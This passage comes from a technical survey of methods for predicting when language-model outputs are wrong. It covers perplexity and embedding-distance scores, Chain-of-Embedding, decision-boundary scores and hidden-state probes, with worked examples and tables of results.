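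Ren and colleagues judge such scores with a *quality-against-abstention curve*. For each abstention rate $\alpha$, they withhold the share $\alpha$ of outputs with the worst scores and average the quality of the rest. Suppose five summaries are rated 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, an average of 3.2. With a perfect score, the summary rated 1 would be withheld first, raising the average to 3.75, and then the one rated 2, raising it to 4.33. With a random score, the average would stay at about 3.2 at any abstention rate. A good score therefore produces a curve that rises early.

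For summaries, distance gave a better curve than perplexity at almost every abstention rate. For translations, perplexity was better until the system withheld more than about 65% of outputs, and distance was better above that rate. A score that combined the two was best at nearly every rate on both tasks.

### What perplexity and distance each predict

The correlations within each source give the clearest reason for combining them. *Kendall's rank correlation* is the share of output pairs that the score and the human rating put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that about 63% of pairs agree. The signs in this table are set so that a positive number means the score predicts quality in the intended direction.

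| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | Chats | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative input distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicted quality best on familiar BBC articles (a correlation of 0.256) and hardly at all on chats (0.068). With 100 examples per source, correlations of up to about 0.13 could arise by chance, so perplexity may be unrelated to quality on chats. The difference between the two correlations is only just larger than chance would explain, but the steady decline across the four sources makes it more convincing.

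Input distance had almost no correlation with quality within three of the four sources, but the correlation reached 0.336 when Ren's group pooled them. Most of its predictive power therefore came from differences between sources, since summaries of chats were worse than summaries of news. On a service that handled only BBC articles, input distance would be nearly useless for deciding when to abstain. Output distance also predicted quality within the unfamiliar sources, perhaps because a broken summary itself has an unusual embedding.

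A separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary scored 0.337 on BBC articles, better than perplexity, and 0.381 on the pooled data, nearly matching output distance. It takes more compute because every summary must pass through a second model.

### Adding percentile ranks

Perplexity and distance have different scales, so adding the raw numbers would let the larger one decide. Ren and colleagues first convert each score to a *percentile rank*. If an input has rank $R$ among $N$ inputs, counting from the lowest score, its percentile rank is $100R/N$. The combined score is the sum of the two percentile ranks. Here are three made-up articles:

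| Article | Perplexity | Relative distance | Percentile ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 60 | 33 and 100 | 133 |
| B | 1.4 | −30 | 67 and 33 | 100 |
| C | 2.5 | 10 | 100 and 67 | 167 |

Article A might be an unfamiliar story for which the model produced a confident stock phrase. It would rank as the safest of the three on perplexity alone. It ranks second on the sum, behind B, so the system would withhold C first and then A. Adding the raw values instead would give 61.1, −28.6 and 12.5, the same order as distance alone.

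The example also shows that equal weights let A's very low perplexity offset its very large distance, so a stock phrase can still get through when the abstention rate is low. Percentile ranks also depend on the other inputs in the list. A live system that scores requests one at a time would have to rank each one against stored scores from past requests, which should resemble current traffic.

On the pooled summaries, the sum reached 0.415. Ren's group also trained a linear regression on 10% of the data, using word overlap with reference summaries as the measure of quality, and it did about as well, at 0.422. For translations, perplexity had a correlation of 0.286 with BLEURT on the pooled data, input distance 0.195 and their sum 0.361. The sum also beat COMET, a separate model trained on human judgments of translations, which reached 0.336.

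These gains depend on the mix of sources. Three quarters of the rated summaries came from outside the BBC. On BBC articles alone, adding output distance to perplexity lowered the correlation from 0.256 to 0.250, so a service that receives mostly familiar inputs would gain little.

### The TV Score and correct answers

A mathematical answer is usually either right or wrong. Wang and colleagues tested whether the TV Score also predicts correctness on a mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems. On Llama2-7B, its Kendall correlation with correctness was 0.161 for far shifts and 0.159 for near shifts, compared with 0.078 and 0.074 for the best older score. On GPT2-XL, the TV Score's correlations were 0.138 and 0.131.

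Doubling the best earlier correlation sounds impressive, but 0.16 is still weak. If a share $p$ of answers is correct and no two scores are equal, the correlation $\tau$ and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones are related by

$$\tau = (2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 if half the answers are correct and 0.69 if a tenth are. For comparison, the TV Score's AUROC for distinguishing in-distribution problems from far-shift ones was 0.988.

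Even this modest correlation may arise entirely because the score distinguishes ID from OOD problems. A score that separated the two groups perfectly, but didn't predict correctness within either, would still have a correlation of 0.16 if the model solved 10% of the ID problems and none of the OOD ones, or 52% of the ID problems and 30% of the OOD ones. Correlations within each group, like those for summaries, would show whether the score also predicts correctness among problems from the same source.

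The measurements are also rough. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, so "14" could pass when the right answer was 4. Their Spearman correlations should be about 22% larger than their Kendall correlations when the outcome is either right or wrong. For the TV Score on Llama2-7B, the Spearman correlations were slightly smaller, which suggests that the two calculations handled ties differently or contain an error.

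### Chain-of-Embedding

Much of the same group then designed a trajectory score to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same path of average output embeddings, $h_0 \rightarrow h_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow h_L$, but score each answer from its own path alone, without a reference set or labelled answers. "Output-free" means that the method ignores the output probabilities, but the model still has to generate an answer first.

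For each pair of adjacent layers, the method measures the length $M$ of the change and the angle $A$ between the two embeddings. It divides both by the corresponding values for the whole path from first to last layer, and averages the difference:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l, h_{l+1})}{M(h_0, h_L)} - \frac{A(h_l, h_{l+1})}{A(h_0, h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be correct. For example, a two-dimensional path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) scores 0 if it goes straight through (0.5, 0.5), because its steps add up to the direct distance and its angles add up to the direct angle. If it goes through (3, 3) instead, the angles are the same but the path is 5.1 times as long as the direct line, and the score is about 2.05. A longer path therefore raises the score when the angles stay the same. In an initial test on Qwen2-7B, correct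 answers had longer paths and smaller changes of angle than wrong answers.

Like D²HScore, Chain-of-Embedding therefore treats a lot of movement between layers as a good sign, while the TV Score treats it as a warning.

A variant called CoE-C represents each change as an arrow with length $M$ and direction $A$, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the result by $L$. This limits the effect of one extreme angle. Adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the score unchanged, so CoE-C responds to how much the angles vary between layers, not their overall size.

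Wang and colleagues tested both variants on seven models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, averaged over the models.

| Domain | Perplexity | Best older score | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
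| Reading comprehension | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

The averages do not show a serious failure on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, where CoE-R scored 0.384, so it tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones. CoE-C scored 0.772 on the same answers. Without labelled answers, a user could not tell that CoE-R had reversed. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer approach for models that write out long reasoning, adding second-order changes between layers.

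### Distance from the model's own decision boundaries

Another way to avoid a reference set is to use the weights that turn the final hidden state into token probabilities. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two scores from image classifiers in this way in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. The weights consist of a vector $w_v$ for each token $v$. The logit $f_v$ is the dot product of $w_v$ and the final hidden state $z$, plus a constant in some models.

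*NCI*, short for Neural Collapse-inspired, measures how closely $z$ points towards the weight vector of the most likely token $\hat{c}$:

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat{c}}^\top (z - \mu)}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

*fDBD*, a fast decision-boundary detector, measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token became the most likely one. It averages this distance over $k$ alternative tokens:

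$$s_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} \frac{f_{\hat{c}} - f_c}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert \, \lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

Low values of either score indicate uncertainty. The method averages them over all the tokens in the answer.

The vector $\mu$ should be the average hidden state over the training data, which outsiders can't compute. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where all the logits are as equal as possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, this is the origin. The substitute achieved an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.628 for an average computed from the training questions of CSQA, a set of commonsense questions.

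Suppose a model has two tokens with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and $\mu$ is the origin. At the hidden state $z = (3, 1)$, the logits are 6 and 2, NCI is 1.90 and fDBD is 0.45. At (2.2, 1.8), which is much nearer the boundary between the two tokens, NCI is 1.55 and fDBD is 0.10. Doubling the hidden state from (3, 1) to (6, 2) changes neither score but raises the softmax probability of the first token from 0.982 to 0.9997. Both scores are therefore unaffected by confidence that comes only from the length of the hidden state.

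Liu and colleagues compared the scores on CSQA and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The fDBD results here use every alternative token, which avoids using labelled answers to choose $k$.

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
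| CoE-R | 0.471 | 0.501 | 0.456 | 0.628 | 0.751 | 0.721 |
| CoE-C | 0.588 | 0.607 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.755 | 0.720 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

These figures are an outside check on Chain-of-Embedding. The method still worked on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.2-3B CoE-R was at or below chance and CoE-C did worse than perplexity on all three datasets. On CSQA with four sizes of Qwen3, both variants scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

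fDBD beat perplexity by 0.057 on average. Perplexity is a weak opponent, though. Liu and colleagues also tested several other ways to get confidence from a single answer, such as asking the model whether its answer is true. Against the best of these output-based scores on each dataset, fDBD led by only 0.02 to 0.04. No single one was best everywhere, so fDBD's main practical advantage may be consistency. It added less than 1 millisecond per token to a generation time of about 32.

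The advantage held on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where fDBD scored 0.806 on GSM8K and perplexity scored 0.769. NCI scored 0.758, slightly below perplexity. Liu and colleagues warn that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. A detector for bare numerical answers could have the same problem.

These scores come from OOD detection, but the experiments tested whether answers were right, not whether inputs were unfamiliar. The scores also use little internal information beyond the logits. For example, when $\mu$ is the origin and the model adds no bias to the logits, NCI is the highest logit divided by the norm of the hidden state.

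### Learning to read the trajectory

A builder who has answers labelled right or wrong can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether an answer is wrong. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (ICML 2026) trains one on the shape of the path that the last prompt token's internal state takes through the layers. The model uses that token's final state to predict the answer letter of a multiple-choice question.

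Each layer has a component that processes tokens separately and adds an update $m_l$ to the token's hidden state. The method adds up these updates and computes eleven features per layer, two of which are numerically identical. One compares the direction of each update with that of the last. Another divides the length of the total change so far by the length of the path:

$$\text{coherence}_l = \frac{\lVert m_1 + \dots + m_l \rVert}{\lVert m_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert m_l \rVert}$$

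After updates of (3, 0) and (0, 4), the total change has length 5 and the path has length 7, so coherence is 0.71. If the second update had been (−3, 0), coherence would be 0, because the updates would cancel. The probe is a logistic regression on these features and on their products with the probability of the chosen letter. A penalty during training sets many of its weights to zero.

The paper reports the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). To compute it, answers are added one at a time, from most to least confident, and the error rate among those added so far is averaged over all the steps. A lower AURC is better. If three answers, starting with the most confident, are right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, and the AURC is 0.28. Moving the wrong answer to the end lowers it to 0.11.

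The probe improved on the probability of the chosen letter in 41 of 45 combinations of nine models and five datasets. The largest gain was on MMLU exam questions with Llama-3.2-3B, where AURC (multiplied by 100) fell from 50.5 to 28.7. With Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions, it fell only from 11.1 to 10.9. The probe generally helped most where the letter probability did worst.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 labelled answers per dataset, while the letter probability was used without any training. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the overall error rate, so if Llama-3.2-3B got fewer than half of the MMLU questions wrong, its letter probability ranked answers worse than chance. In that case, a classifier trained on the probabilities alone could have improved the ranking by reversing it. The paper doesn't show how much the trajectory adds, because it has no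 trained baseline that uses only the model's output.

The probe shows that two equally confident answers can develop differently across the model's layers. On a summarization dataset, errors tended to occur with large updates near the last layers that departed from the earlier direction. On a reading-comprehension dataset, they tended to occur with sideways movement in the middle layers. But these patterns are specific to the task, and when the researchers tested probes on a dataset left out of training, the probes beat the letter probability in only some cases.

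### How much hidden states add

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states improve a strong predictor built without them, a comparison that most probe studies leave out. They trained a classifier on each of several other kinds of information, including the text of the prompt and answer, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples, and trained another classifier to combine the results. They then added the prediction of a classifier trained on hidden states as one more input and measured the improvement on the same test examples.

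One task asked the model to name entries in two public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. An answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors:

| Task and model | Output information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
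| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A probe on hidden states detected when a model was making something up with an AUROC of 0.978, but on the identifier task, hidden states added almost nothing to what the output already provided. Li and colleagues conclude that a probe's performance by itself doesn't establish its added value, and the table supports this conclusion.

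The gain of 0.004 shouldn't be taken as typical, however. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in the answer reached 0.983, because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so it could largely memorize which ones were fake. The gain of 0.004 closed about 39% of Qwen's remaining gap to a perfect score, while Llama's gain of 0.039 on the multiple-choice task closed about 17% of its gap.

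The estimated gain from using hidden states also depends on the strength of the baseline. For Llama on multiple choice, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of the model's responses to the output information. A study that compares a probe only with perplexity will tend to overstate what hidden states contribute.

Using hidden states can also save compute. On multiple choice, a single hidden state did slightly better than all the output information together, even though that information included repeated samples. The probe might therefore be the better choice when there isn't enough compute to answer each question several times, provided there are labelled answers to train it on.

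### When the task changes

A probe learns how hidden states relate to errors on its training data, and that relationship may not hold on other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, to measure how quickly probes fail as the training data becomes less like the test data.

Their measure, the *prediction-rejection ratio*, uses the same idea as the quality-against-abstention curve. It equals 1 if withholding outputs by their score gives the best possible order, and 0 if the order is no better than chance. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Sequence probability, the probability of the whole answer, needs no training.

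| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many datasets, but not the test one | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when it had been trained on the dataset it was tested on. Some choices that barely mattered on familiar data had a large effect on new tasks. Averaged over two models and three datasets, a probe that used the average of all answer tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 on a different task. A probe that used only the last token scored 0.57 and 0.09.

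Long answers were harder for every method. The middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on new data, and sequence probability was at chance throughout. These results depend partly on the automatic measure of correctness. When another language model judged the answers, the probe scored somewhat higher on new data, at 0.08 to 0.14, but was still weak.

The hidden states still seem to contain information about errors, because probes trained separately on each dataset worked. But the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers changes between datasets. A builder therefore needs labelled answers from the task the system will perform, and more when that task changes.

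Stacey and colleagues also used novelty to decide how much to rely on the probe, rather than to refuse unfamiliar inputs. Their *Hybrid Back-Off* method measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training data. It relies mainly on the probe when the input is close to that data, and increasingly on sequence probability when it is farther away. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than the probe or sequence probability alone, and 0.57 to 0.61 under the four shifts.

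For the three largest shifts the result was exactly 0.57, so the hybrid had in effect stopped using the probe. This prevents the probe from doing harm, but it doesn't help when sequence probability is also unreliable. On long answers, the hybrid did worse than the probe even on familiar data, at 0.20 against 0.32. The hybrid also ranks each input against the rest of the test set, so a live service would need a stored set of scores, as it would for Ren's percentile ranks.
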